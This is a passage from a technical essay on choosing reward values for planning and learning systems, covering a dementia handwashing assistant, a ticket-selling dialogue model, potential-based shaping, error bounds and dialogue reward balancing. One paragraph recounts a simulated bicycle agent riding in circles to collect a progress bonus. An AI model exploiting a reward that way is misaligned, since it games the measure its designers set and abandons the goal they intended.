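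A large enough penalty would stop the notice, but the cause may lie in the sensing. The model includes finishing as a virtual step to mark the end of the task, and this step involves no movement of its own for a camera to detect. In simulation, the person at the keyboard could enter a reading that the hands were washed, but at the sink the system had to interpret video of a man walking away. If this lowered the system's estimate of the probability that he had finished, the prompt would have become worthwhile again. A sensor that detects when someone has left the sink might solve the problem without delaying help for a client who has stopped early.

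### The same remedy in other systems

Members of the same group had a similar problem with a robot that sets reaching exercises for people recovering from a stroke. *People, Sensors, Decisions*, by Hoey, Monk and Mihailidis, reports a pilot study in which one therapist reviewed the robot's decisions for one patient over two weeks. The therapist agreed with 94 per cent of its choices of distance and 90 per cent of those of resistance, but with only 43 per cent of its decisions about stopping. The robot called for breaks more often than the therapist wanted, and the researchers suggest a higher penalty for stopping.

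That may be the right correction if the reward function overstated the value of rest. But the designers also specified by hand how fatigue affects a patient's performance. If the robot was overestimating fatigue, a higher penalty for breaks would eliminate needless ones along with some that an exhausted patient needed. A therapist's agreement rate can't show which explanation is correct, and one patient is too few to show whether either applies to others.

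Dialogue designers tune rewards the same way. In *Practical dialogue manager development using POMDPs*, Bui, van Schooten and Hofs gave a question-answering system a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for everything else. The resulting policy tried to confirm callers' questions before they had asked any. Confirming and asking both earned 0, so the rewards did not directly discourage confirming too early. A reward slightly above 0 for asking an open question solved the problem. They also found that policies were very sensitive to small changes in the relative size of the rewards, and they had to find workable values by experiment.

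Some of the unexpected behaviour was an improvement, and the researchers would have lost it if they had treated every surprise as a fault in the reward values. Several of the planner's policies confirmed more than once in a row, which the researchers' hand-written rules did not do. When they adapted those rules to follow strategies the planner had found, the rules performed significantly better.

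### Propose, solve, simulate, inspect, revise

The designers in these cases all start by proposing reward values, usually by fixing the reward for success and setting the others relative to it. They run a planner to solve the model, then simulate the resulting policy and inspect what it does. They revise the values or another part of the model and repeat the process.

How often designers can adjust the reward values and check the resulting policy depends on how long the planner takes. The 2005 handwashing MDP took 64 minutes to solve, but the POMDP version took almost 43 hours. A wait that long makes it tempting to accept the first values that remove a fault without checking whether nearby values do the same.

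Simulation exposes faults only in the situations it covers. In the handwashing run that Grześ and colleagues set out step by step, the client forgot the steps but did each one after one or more prompts. When he did not respond to prompts for soap, the system prompted him to turn on the tap instead. Because he never undid a step, the run could not show how the policy treats someone who goes back to the soap after rinsing. Bui and colleagues ran at least 10,000 simulated conversations for each test, which covers far more situations. But each test produces an average return, which does not show whether the behaviour looks right.

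The faults found by inspecting a policy depend on who inspects it. SC knew at once that the extra prompt was wrong because he had a definite idea of what should happen at the end of the task. The COACH designers were satisfied with a policy that other professionals then marked down for reasons the designers had not considered, such as the order in which the soap and tap are used.

A reward value is the easiest thing for designers to change. SC had to edit one cell of a table, whereas a better user model requires recordings of patients and a better sensor requires an engineer. Designers are therefore likely to use reward values to correct errors that began elsewhere in the model. After several rounds of tuning, the penalty for a prompt may partly reflect how much the prompt bothers the person and partly compensate for a poor camera or a wrong guess about fatigue. The designer then has no simple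 way to separate these effects, and the penalty may need tuning again if someone installs a better camera.

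## What the values mean: ratios and equivalent reward functions

The effect of SC's 0.5 penalty for a prompt depended on the reward of 15 for finishing the task. If finishing had earned 150 with the same penalty, the system would have repeated the final prompt whenever the chance that the client had not finished was above about 0.6 per cent, instead of about 6 per cent. A single reward value is therefore not enough to predict how a system will behave or to infer what its designer cares about. The ticket seller is simple enough to show exactly which combinations of values matter.

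### When to stop asking

Let G be the gain from printing the right ticket, L the loss from printing the wrong one and c the penalty for asking a question, all written as positive numbers. Let p be the probability that the system's best guess at the caller's journey is right, as estimated by the system. Suppose that one question would always reveal the right ticket and, for now, that rewards are not discounted.

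If the system sells at once, its expected return is pG − (1 − p)L. If it asks first, it gets G − c for certain. Selling at once is at least as good when

pG − (1 − p)L ≥ G − c

Collecting the terms gives (1 − p)(G + L) ≤ c, or

p ≥ 1 − c/(G + L)

A wrong ticket earns G + L less reward than a correct one, because the system misses the gain G and also incurs the loss L. The system should therefore take the risk when the chance of an error, multiplied by G + L, is no more than the reward lost by asking the question that would prevent it.

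| Right ticket | Wrong ticket | Question | Confidence needed to sell without asking | Questions that one error is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | −10 | −1 | 0.95 | 20 |
| +10 | −100 | −1 | 0.991 | 110 |
| +10 | −10 | −4 | 0.80 | 5 |
| +1 | −1 | −0.1 | 0.95 | 20 |
| +15 | −5 | −1 | 0.95 | 20 |

The first, fourth and fifth rows have different numbers but produce the same behaviour. The three values affect this decision only through the ratio c/(G + L). The system asks the caller a question only when the risk of a wrong ticket exceeds this ratio.

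The ratio can be read as a claim about how much of the caller's time is worth spending to avoid an error. With Williams's values of 10 for the right ticket, −10 for the wrong one and −1 per question, getting the wrong ticket instead of the right one is as bad as answering 20 extra questions. If a question takes ten seconds, that is a little over three minutes. In the third row it is 50 seconds, which is hard to believe for a mistake that a traveller may discover at the station. A designer can judge whether these times are reasonable even without an opinion about a value like −4.

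If the −10 for a wrong ticket should have been −30, the threshold should have been 0.975 instead of 0.95. The two policies differ only when the system's confidence lies between those thresholds. The loss from setting the reward wrong has a theoretical bound, which here is one point per call.

Real questions are less informative than the formula assumes, so the true threshold is lower. After the speech recogniser that is right 70 per cent of the time has returned "Boston" twice, the belief in Boston is about 0.92, which is below 0.95. But if the system asked again and the recogniser returned "Austin", Boston would still be the most likely city, at about 0.79. One more question could not change which ticket the system sells, so selling immediately is better. Discounting also lowers the threshold. With γ = 0.95, waiting a turn shrinks the gain from 10 to 9.5, so asking a question effectively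 reduces the reward by 1.5 and the threshold falls to 0.925.

The first and fifth rows stop being equivalent if the system can also transfer the caller to a human operator, for a reward of 0. Selling is then better than transferring only if p is above L/(G + L), which is 0.5 in the first row and 0.25 in the fifth. Each new kind of outcome adds another ratio that the designer has to get right. COACH has six reward values, and so five ratios. One of these compares the penalty for the mildest prompt with the reward for a finished task. If these are −4 and +300, a prompt is worth giving only if it raises the chance of finishing by at least 1.33 percentage points. With the journal report's penalty of −3, the threshold is 1 point.

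### Changes that make no difference

Two reward functions are equivalent if the same policies are optimal under both. Multiplying every reward value by the same positive number always gives an equivalent function, because every policy's return is multiplied by that number and their ranking stays the same. For example, the fourth row of the table is the first row divided by ten. The researchers who advised SC could therefore pick 15 arbitrarily for a finished task, since that choice only set the scale for the other values.

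The multiplication has to apply to every reward value. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, warns about learning programs that clip rewards, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. Clipping the ticket seller's rewards to between −1 and 1 would change them to +1, −1 and −1. The threshold would drop to 0.5, although the designer's file would still list the rewards as 10, −10 and −1.

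In Knox's formulation, adding the same number to every reward is safe only if all possible courses of events from a given state have the same length, which includes tasks that run forever. If every call lasted exactly 20 turns, and the system kept collecting rewards on idle turns after the sale, adding 2 per turn would give every policy 40 more points. In an endless task with γ = 0.95, adding 2 per turn is also worth 40 to every policy, because 2/(1 − 0.95) = 40.

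A telephone call ends when the system sells a ticket, and the system chooses when to sell. Suppose a designer adds 2 to the reward for every action. A question now earns +1 instead of −1, a right ticket +12 and a wrong one −8. Without discounting, a call with n questions and the right ticket earns n + 12, so another question always increases the total. The optimal policy is therefore to keep asking questions and never sell a ticket.

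Discounting does not necessarily fix the design. At γ = 0.95, asking forever is worth 20 points and selling the right ticket immediately is worth only 12, so the system never sells. At γ = 0.9, asking forever is worth 10, so the system eventually sells, but only once its confidence reaches 0.99. With the original values and the same discount factor, it would have sold at 0.90.

The fault is obvious when the system asks endless questions, but a smaller addition is harder to notice. Adding 0.5 to every reward leaves a question at −0.5, which still looks like a sensible penalty. Without discounting, this raises the threshold from 0.95 to 0.975, exactly as if the designer had decided that wrong tickets were twice as serious.

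### Rewards for intermediate steps

Designers often add rewards along the way to help a program learn, a practice called reward shaping. *Reward Shaping with Recurrent Neural Networks for Speeding up On-Line Policy Learning* (Su, Vandyke and colleagues, 2015) describes the problem this addresses in dialogue systems. The reward for success comes only when the conversation ends, and until then every turn earns −1, whether or not it was sensible. A learner therefore has to explore many bad conversations before it discovers what leads to success.

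A simple bonus for progress can go wrong in the same way as the positive reward for questions. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the main theorem in this area, cites an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The bicycle rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres near its starting point, collecting the reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal. Klassen reduces the problem to a few states in which every move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. With a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal, a move forward and a move back give +1 in total, so the learner can collect unlimited reward by repeating them.

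COACH could have had this problem, because people with dementia often go back a step. The designers limited its +3 reward to first arrivals by adding a variable that records the furthest step the person has reached and never moves backwards. When the videotaped actor returned to the soap, only the record of his current step went back, so his second rinse earned nothing. This variable makes the model larger, because the system has to distinguish states that look identical at the sink but have different histories.

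Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a general remedy. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state. A move from state s to state s′ then earns, in addition to its ordinary reward,

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The learner gains a bonus when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses the same amount when it moves back. In Klassen's example, potentials that rise by 3 with each state give +3 for a move forward and −3 for a move back. These cancel, so the learner still loses 2 points over the two moves, as it did without the bonus.

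The proof that this cannot change the best policy takes a few lines. Write out the discounted sum of the extra rewards over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). The second also contributes +γ²Φ(s₂), which the third cancels, and so on down the line. Only the two ends of the sum survive. The last term is zero if the designer gives the end of the episode a potential of zero, and in an endless task it shrinks to zero through discounting, as long as the potentials stay within fixed limits. Therefore

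shaped return = original return − Φ(s₀)

Every policy starts from the same state and so loses the same amount, whatever it does afterwards. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, and a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal. Klassen notes that a task without discounting also requires every policy to eventually reach the end.

The ticket seller shows how different equivalent reward functions can look. Let the potential be 2 for each end of the journey that the caller has supplied and 0 once the call is over, with no discounting. The system then receives −1 + 2 = +1 for asking for the origin, +1 for asking for the destination, and 10 − 4 = 6 for printing the right ticket. The total is 8, as it was with the original values. A wrong ticket still brings the total to −12. A third question that adds nothing new receives −1, so asking it only lowers the total.

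The first question thus earns −1 under one reward function and +1 under another, though both define the same task. Adding 2 to the reward for every question also gives the first question +1, but it changes the task so that the best call never ends. Someone who saw only the first question's reward could not tell these cases apart.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about how states follow one another, any change without this form, other than positive scaling, can alter which policy is best in some task. Other changes may be harmless in a particular task, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes all the changes that preserve the optimal policies. The fifth row of the table is an instance of shaping, though it looks like an exception. It adds 5 to every ticket, right or wrong, which is equivalent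 to using a potential of −5 during the call and 0 afterwards.

COACH's +3 bonus is part of what its reward function defines as good, unlike a potential, which adds nothing to that definition. The bonus also depends on a change in the state, since the furthest step only ever advances, but the system keeps the points if the person stops halfway. A policy that gets someone as far as rinsing therefore scores higher than one that gets them only to the soap, as the designers intended. A planner that works backwards from the 300 points for finishing doesn't need the bonus to work out how to get there.

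Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains why a potential can still speed up learning. It proves that a program with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a program that has no shaping rewards but starts its estimates of each action's value at the potentials. A potential therefore works as a first guess, which the program corrects with experience. The ideal guess would be the true value of each state, but a designer who knew those values would already have nearly solved the problem.

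Su and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated conversations to predict the return from what had happened so far, and used its predictions as potentials for a conversational restaurant guide. Across 400 conversations with people recruited online, the guide learned faster at first than one that received only the basic rewards. The researchers contrast this with spreading experts' ratings over the turns of a conversation and using the result as the reward function itself. That may also speed up learning, but it changes the policy the program learns.

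### Utilities or controls

The theorems establish when two sets of reward values are equivalent, but not what the values represent. A designer can treat them as utilities, which measure how good or bad outcomes are for someone, or as controls to adjust until the system behaves well.

If the values are utilities, they can be right or wrong, and a designer can check them by asking the person responsible for the ticket service to choose between two calls. In one, the caller answers an extra question and certainly gets the right ticket. In the other, the caller is not asked the question but has a 5 per cent chance of getting the wrong ticket. If the person finds the calls equally good, their preferences match the values 10, −10 and −1. If they would accept at most a 1 per cent chance of the wrong ticket, the penalty for a question should be a hundredth of G + L. Knox takes this view, counting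 a reward function as aligned with a person if it ranks gambles over outcomes as the person would. He uses the same kind of comparison to calculate the crash risk that published driving rewards imply.

The practical advantage of utilities is that they don't need to change when the rest of the system does. If the speech recogniser improves, for example, a wrong ticket is still just as annoying to the user, so the designer updates the probabilities and the planner computes a new policy with the same reward values.

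Treating rewards as utilities also requires assumptions about what people want. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al., 2022) sets out the conditions under which maximising a sum of rewards can express a goal. According to *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), preferences between gambles must be consistent in the usual sense and also satisfy an additivity axiom; otherwise the model needs a multiplier on the rewards. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a single number per step cannot represent goals that a person regards as incomparable.

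COACH's −1000 for calling a caregiver was plainly a control, since it served only to keep the system from taking that action. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) gives the best argument for treating rewards in general as controls. The researchers placed a simulated animal in a 36-square grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness, their measure of success, rose by 1 for every step on which it was not hungry. Water did not directly raise fitness, but the animal could not eat while thirsty. It learned by trial and error over 75,000 steps, from a reward function that assigned one value to each combination of hunger and thirst.

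The researchers tried 3,240 such functions. Every function that beat the best of those ignoring thirst penalised thirst while the animal was hungry, even though thirst was not part of the goal. The most successful one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry only. Performance peaked at this thirst penalty of 0.04, and animals with too strong an incentive to avoid thirst spent their time drinking and ate too little. The most successful function also gave 1.0 for being fed and thirsty, and 0.5 for being fed and not thirsty. This is absurd as a statement of what is good for the animal, though such states were rare enough that the values may have mattered little.

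A second experiment put the food in boxes that the animal had to open. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps, so nothing the animal did in that period could raise its fitness. The best of about 54,000 reward functions rewarded it for opening boxes anyway. When the food arrived, the animal already knew how to get it, while an animal rewarded only for eating still had to learn.

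These animals needed the extra rewards because they were limited learners. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested that explanation by varying how many steps ahead a simulated bird could plan as it searched three corridors for worms. The researchers wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible, and they let its reward include a bonus for actions it had not taken recently. The bonus helped greatly at intermediate planning depths. Once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach a worm from anywhere, no other reward could do better than a reward for worms alone.

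In another version, the bird could not see the worm from a distance or remember where it had looked. With a reward for worms alone, it ate almost none, fewer than a bird that moved at random. The researchers cared only about worms eaten, but the best reward function weighted novelty nearly seven times as heavily as food, so a reader could not infer their goal from the weights. With that function, the bird ate about 0.075 worms per step, compared with 0.006 for random movement.

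A version of the ticket seller that cannot plan shows the same effect. Williams mentions dialogue systems that choose whichever action has the highest immediate value (a discount factor of 0), and says that designing their values can take more trial and error. With the original numbers, such a system compares −1 for a question with 20p − 10 for a sale, so it sells as soon as its confidence p reaches 0.45. To restore the threshold of 0.95, the designer has to set the value of a question to +9. The caller still dislikes questions just as much, but the +9 also includes the future benefit of asking, which a planner would have calculated for itself.

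Whether distorted values can be justified therefore depends on the program that uses them. The 2005 handwashing MDP had an exact solution, so distorting its values could not have improved the result as long as the user model was right. A distorted penalty might help an approximate planner like SC's, or a system with a poor camera. But treating the reward as a setting to adjust requires a separate statement of the goal to judge the results. Singh and colleagues could count meals to find out which distortions helped, and Sorg and colleagues could count worms. In hand tuning, there is usually only the designer's sense of what looks right.

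Knox recommends writing the reward function, which measures outcomes, separately from any shaping function, which guides learning. The designer can then plot both returns during training and see if the shaped return rises while the real one falls. Of the eight automated driving papers with shaped rewards that he examined in detail, none explained which rewards defined the goal and which helped the program learn.

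## What an optimal policy guarantees when the values are guesses

A designer who keeps the reward function separate from any shaping, as Knox recommends, may still have guessed its values. Engineers still call the planner's policy optimal. This means only that, if the planner solved the problem exactly, no other policy has a higher expected return under the written reward function and the assumed user model. Whether the policy serves the intended objective depends on how far the written values are from the intended ones and on which outcomes have the wrong values.

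### The conditions behind the word

An error in the user model can undermine the guarantee. *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers two models of the same task that assign different probabilities to what follows each action. It proves that if those differences add up to at most ε₀ for any one action, and each step earns at most 1, the best achievable returns in the two models differ by at most H²ε₀, where H is the number of steps. Suppose a designer assumes that 75 per cent of people respond to a prompt, when in fact 70 per cent do. The share who respond is off by 0.05 and so is the share who don't, so ε₀ is 0.1. Over ten steps the bound is 10² × 0.1 = 10, which is also the highest possible return. A five-point error would do much less damage in most tasks, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

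A policy described as optimal is also not always an exact solution. The 2005 handwashing MDP was solved exactly, but planners for POMDPs usually approximate, and learning programs stop after as many conversations as the designer can run. An approximate planner can pick the wrong action when two actions are closer in value than its error, as may have happened with SC's final prompt.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2006), a position paper from Microsoft Research, Paek argues that any manual change to an optimal policy makes it non-optimal, but that this may not matter much, since the policy was optimal only for the data behind it. Paek also objects to the common practice of comparing an optimised policy with hand-written rules by average reward. The optimised policy starts with an advantage because nobody tuned the rules to maximise that reward.

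The guarantee helps designers find faults. If a policy behaves badly and the planner solved the model exactly, the designer can rule out the planner and look for the mistake in the reward values or the model.

### How much wrong values can cost

Suppose the user model is right, the planner is exact, and every written reward is within ε of the intended one. For any single policy, the written and intended returns then differ by at most

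ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

Let the computed policy be the one that is best for the written rewards, and the ideal policy the one that is best for the intended rewards. Then

intended return of the computed policy
≥ written return of the computed policy − ε/(1 − γ)
≥ written return of the ideal policy − ε/(1 − γ)
≥ intended return of the ideal policy − 2ε/(1 − γ)

The middle step holds because no policy earns a higher return than the computed one under the written rewards. The other two steps each allow for the largest possible difference between written and intended returns, which is ε/(1 − γ). The computed policy's intended return is therefore at most 2ε/(1 − γ) below the best possible. *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs* (2024) proves this bound as a lemma.

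With ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.95, the limit is 2 × 0.5/0.05 = 20, which equals the reward the Cambridge restaurant guide received for a successful call. A designer whose guesses are all within half a point of the true values therefore cannot be sure that the policy is any better than one that fails every time. The limit is 10 if γ is 0.9 and 100 if γ is 0.99, because a higher γ gives a small error that recurs at every step longer to accumulate.

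A loss this large can occur in a system that runs indefinitely and can repeat either of two routines. The intended rewards are 1 per step for one and 0 for the other, but the designer writes 0.5 for both. The planner may then choose the worse routine, which loses 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20 in discounted reward.

The bound usually overstates the loss by a lot. It counts differences that don't affect the policy, such as those from multiplying every reward by ten or adding a potential. It also treats every reward as wrong at every step. If the ticket seller's −10 for a wrong ticket should have been −30, then ε is 20 and the bound is 800, but a call can earn at most 10 and the actual loss was at most one point.

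The loss is small because the computed policy rarely sells a wrong ticket. The intended and written rewards differ only in the penalty for a wrong ticket, which is 20 larger in the intended rewards. No policy can therefore score higher on the intended rewards than on the written ones, so the loss is at most 20 times the computed policy's rate of wrong tickets. The system sells only when it is at least 95 per cent confident. If its confidence is accurate and a question always reveals the right ticket, the rate of wrong tickets is at most 5 per cent and the loss is at most 20 × 0.05 = 1.

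A designer can measure this rate from calls and so limit the damage from a penalty that is too mild. The damage from a penalty that is too harsh is harder to check, because it depends on how many more wrong tickets the ideal policy would have sold in exchange for shorter calls, and the designer has never computed that policy. Logs from an overcautious system contain few errors and many questions, which may look like good behaviour.

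### Why behaviour changes in jumps

Designers who tune by hand watch behaviour rather than return, and behaviour responds to a change in a reward value quite differently. Consider two policies for a telephone service. Policy A succeeds in 90 per cent of calls and takes 4 turns on average. Policy B succeeds in 97 per cent and takes 9. If each turn earns −1, a success earns w and there is no discounting, their expected returns are

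A: 0.90w − 4
B: 0.97w − 9

Plotted against the success reward w, each policy is a straight line. B's line starts lower but rises more steeply, and the two cross where 0.07w = 5, at w ≈ 71.

| Success reward | Return of A | Return of B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14.0 | 10.4 | A |
| 70 | 59.0 | 58.9 | A |
| 72 | 60.8 | 60.84 | B |
| 100 | 86.0 | 88.0 | B |

Raising the success reward from 20 to 70 changes nothing, but raising it from 70 to 72 more than doubles the average length of a call and cuts the failure rate from 10% to 3%. Depending on the values tested, a designer might conclude that the reward hardly matters (after trying 20, 40 and 60) or that the system is very sensitive to it (after trying 70 and 75).

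A small error in the reward for success can change the system's behaviour a lot while barely reducing the intended return. If a success is really worth 75 and the designer writes 70, callers get policy A instead of B, and the loss is 0.07 × 75 − 5 = 0.25, or a quarter of a turn. The loss is larger when the intended and written values are far apart on opposite sides of the crossing. For example, it is 3.6 turns if a success is worth 20 and the designer writes 75. These figures assume that a weighted sum of success and turns captures what people want, which it may not if, for instance, no call should ever exceed six turns.

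As *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes, the optimal policy for each weight is the one whose line is highest there, so the best achievable return follows the upper edge of all the lines. That edge is made of straight pieces and gets steeper at each crossing. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves the same for any number of weights. With more weights, the lines become planes, and the break-even points become boundaries between regions where the optimal policy stays the same.

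The size of the jumps depends on which other policies exist. If a policy C succeeds in 94 per cent of calls and takes 6 turns, it is best for success rewards between 50 and 100, and the jump from A to B splits into two smaller ones. A policy that succeeds in 93 per cent and takes 7 turns would not be best at any success reward. Large systems have many possible policies, so their behaviour may change in steps too small to notice. Large jumps remain where no policy is a good compromise between two ways of doing the task.

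### Ties and near-ties

At a break-even point two policies are equally good, and an arbitrarily small change can decide between them. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, proves that this holds in general. If every reward changes by at most ε, the optimal value of each action changes by at most ε/(1 − γ), so values change continuously. But if two actions tie, Xu can raise the value of either one slightly and work backwards to a reward function that produces the new values. This function differs from the original by at most 1 + γ times the increase, and it makes the chosen action the only optimal one.

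Bui and colleagues' question-answering system had a tie of this kind between confirming and asking. Designers also use near-ties deliberately. Xu cites a language model trained to keep its reasoning to a requested length. It earned 1 for a correct answer and lost 0.0003 for each token, or piece of a word, by which it missed the target. Many chains of reasoning lead to the same correct answer, so the small penalty determines which of them score highest. The penalty can add up, though, since missing the target by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3.

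There is a matching condition under which small errors do no harm at all. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022) proves that if the best action in every state beats the next best by at least some gap, the optimal policy stays exactly the same as long as every reward error is smaller than

gap × (1 − γ)/2

With γ = 0.95, this bound is one fortieth of the gap, so a policy is guaranteed to stay optimal under errors of up to 0.5 only if the gap is at least 20. SC's final prompt beat doing nothing by 0.107. At the same discount factor, the theorem would cover his policy only for errors below about 0.003, and he was choosing penalties in steps of 0.05. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and many policies stay optimal under much larger errors.

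Xu also analyses entropy regularisation, which removes the jumps by adding a reward for randomness. Instead of always taking the best action, the system chooses each action with a probability that rises smoothly with its value, so a small change in the rewards produces only a small change in the probabilities. In SC's case, if the prompt and silence were the only options and the weight on randomness were 1, a gap of 0.107 would mean prompting about 53 per cent of the time. The policy would be stable, but a person who had finished washing would get an unnecessary reminder on about half of such occasions, so a designer of a care device may well prefer a sharp threshold.

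### Sensitivity in dialogue systems

Research on real designs seems to disagree about how much the values matter. Paek writes that a dialogue system's behaviour is "very sensitive to changes in R", the reward function, which designers almost always set by intuition. Paek reports no experiment and is mainly concerned with developers' control over the system. If a customer complains about one puzzling action, the developer may have to change the rewards, the states, the user model or the discount factor, whereas in a flow chart they could simply edit that step. Paek compares this with speech recognition, where commercial developers often preferred hand-written grammars to statistical models because they could predict the effect of a change.

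This complaint would hold even if changing the rewards never reduced the return much, because a developer who cannot predict which actions will change has little control. Bui and colleagues found that their policies were very sensitive to relative reward values. That finding is closer to a measurement, but some of the sensitivity came from ties.

Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017), in *Reward-Balancing for Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems using Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, measured how dialogue success and length change with the relative weight each gets in the reward. They expected that a system given too much reward for success would have little reason to avoid irritating actions such as repeating itself, and that one given too little might offer something unsuitable before finding out what the user needs.

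The experiments used simulated users in six domains: restaurants and hotels in Cambridge and San Francisco, televisions, and laptops. Training a separate policy for each balance of reward weights would have taken many conversations, so a single program took the weights as an input and trained with a new random balance in each conversation. After 3,000 conversations, it was tested at nine balances, equivalent to valuing a success at about 2 to 180 turns. In every domain, the success rate rose with the weight on success and then levelled off, as expected from the crossing lines, because the most successful policy remains the best beyond the last break-even point.

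Ultes and colleagues then chose by hand a balance for each domain that was on the plateau but near its edge. They trained new policies for 4,000 conversations and compared them with policies trained on the usual success reward of 20. Each turn earned −1 in both cases.

| Domain | Chosen success reward | Success rate with 20 | Turns with 20 | Success rate with chosen reward | Turns with chosen reward |
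|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge restaurants | 14 | 88.8% | 6.4 | 86.2% | 6.3 |
| Cambridge hotels | 30 | 75.1% | 8.1 | 79.8% | 8.2 |
| San Francisco restaurants | 47 | 62.4% | 8.5 | 65.7% | 9.1 |
| San Francisco hotels | 30 | 66.7% | 8.0 | 69.4% | 8.0 |
| Televisions | 30 | 75.7% | 7.4 | 80.5% | 7.4 |
| Laptops | 47 | 44.6% | 7.5 | 54.6% | 8.7 |

(The text of the paper assigns 47 to the San Francisco hotels and 30 to the restaurants, the reverse of its results.)

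All the differences in success rate are statistically significant, but most are modest. More than doubling the success reward raised the rate by ten percentage points for laptops and about three for San Francisco restaurants. For Cambridge restaurants, the new value lowered the success rate. Ultes and colleagues attribute the drop to their method of choosing the weight, because policies trained separately for each balance followed a different curve in that domain.

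These figures also suggest that much of the improvement came from better learning rather than from a different trade-off. Under the original success reward of 20, ignoring discounting, the laptop policy trained on 20 scores 0.446 × 20 − 7.5 = 1.4, while the one trained on 47 scores 0.546 × 20 − 8.7 = 2.2. If training had found the optimal policy for a reward of 20, no other policy could have beaten it by that measure. In all six domains, the policy trained with the larger success reward scores higher under both reward functions, though for San Francisco restaurants the lead at 20 is negligible.

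The likely explanation is that the learner had not found the best policy for a reward of 20, and a larger reward helped it learn. In the laptop domain, the average reward for success (8.9) barely exceeded the penalty for turns (7.5), so good conversations did not stand out much from bad ones. For Cambridge restaurants, they were 17.8 and 6.4, and a reward of 20 was already enough. An exact planner would not have needed the help, so these results probably overstate how much the choice between 20 and 47 matters for such a planner.

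### Sensitivity in simulated movement

In a much larger set of experiments, wide ranges of values worked. Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, trained over 500 policies to control a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. Researchers use such simulations to try out buttons, keyboards and other devices before testing them on people. The reward function combined a bonus for completing the task with penalties for distance from the target and for effort. Training one policy can take 12 to 72 hours, which makes tuning by trial and error slow.

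In one task the arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a display. Without an effort penalty, every tested bonus from 0.5 to 100 led to success in all trials. With a bonus of 0.25 or none, the finger approached the button but usually failed to press it. Larger bonuses slowed learning, which took 12 million steps with a bonus of 8 and 24 million with a bonus of 100. Distance weights from 0.1 to 10 also made little difference to success without the penalty.

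The weights on the bonus and the distance penalty can vary so widely because the two terms rarely conflict. An arm has to approach a button to press it, so a policy that does well on one term tends to do well on the other, and it remains the best policy across a wide range of weights. The effort penalty does conflict with movement, and effort weights of 2 or more tended to reduce success, depending on how the researchers measured effort. With three of their four measures, weights above 10 prevented the arm from completing the task or let it reach only the nearest button.

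A suitable reward value also depends on how often the system can collect it. When the finger had to follow a moving target, it earned the bonus at every moment it was inside the target instead of once per trial. Bonuses between 0.125 and 1 worked well, but a bonus of 8, which had been fine for the buttons, made tracking worse.

Selder and colleagues conclude that designers can choose from "a fairly wide range of combinations" as long as they follow some basic principles. Their result concerns success rates and completion times, which leave out much of the arm's behaviour. With some distance formulas, the arm pressed the red button with the base of the index finger or the back of the hand, often after several attempts, and these presses still counted as successes. Those policies would not be equivalent to a designer who wanted to know how people would use the buttons, or to Paek's developer,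 who has to explain one odd action to a customer.

### When to expect robustness

The three papers are compatible because a success rate can stay the same while individual actions change, and a value can matter a great deal in one range and not at all in another. A designer can expect robustness if the parts of the reward function mostly favour the same behaviour, or if the chosen values are far from any break-even point. Penalties that can occur at every step and actions with equal rewards need more care than a single reward at the end. With a learning program, robustness also depends on whether the rewards make good behaviour easy to discover.

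With an exact planner, a designer can directly find the success rewards at which the best policy changes. Suppose the planner returns policy A for a success reward of 20 and policy B for 150. The designer records each policy's success rate and average number of turns, which give its expected return as a straight line in the success reward. The two lines cross at a reward of about 71, where both policies earn 60.3, so the designer runs the planner again there. If the planner finds nothing better, no third policy is best anywhere between 20 and 150, because the best achievable return, plotted against the reward, can only get steeper as the reward rises. If it returns policy C, which earns 61.1, the designer repeats the check where C's line crosses the other two, at 50 and 100.

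Simulated conversations give only estimates of these break-even points. With 300 conversations for each policy, as in Ultes and colleagues' tests, the seven-point difference in success between A and B would have a margin of error of about four points. Even if the turn counts were exact, the break-even point could be anywhere from about 46 to 160. With 10,000 conversations each, the range would narrow to about 65 to 79. A better speech recogniser would also change the break-even point. If it shortened B's calls from 9 turns to 7, B would overtake A at 43.

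A designer who knows the break-even points doesn't need an exact success reward. To choose among policies A, B and C, the designer only has to decide whether a success is worth fewer than 50 turns, between 50 and 100, or more than 100. A value of 75 can be off by almost a third in either direction without changing the policy, but raising a value of 98 by 3 would change it. The 2014 survey describes an alternative in which users look at the candidate policies and choose one, so nobody has to state a weight. If even that choice is too uncertain, minimax-regret methods look for a policy whose worst possible loss over the whole range of reward values is small.

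## Requirements that no weighting can express

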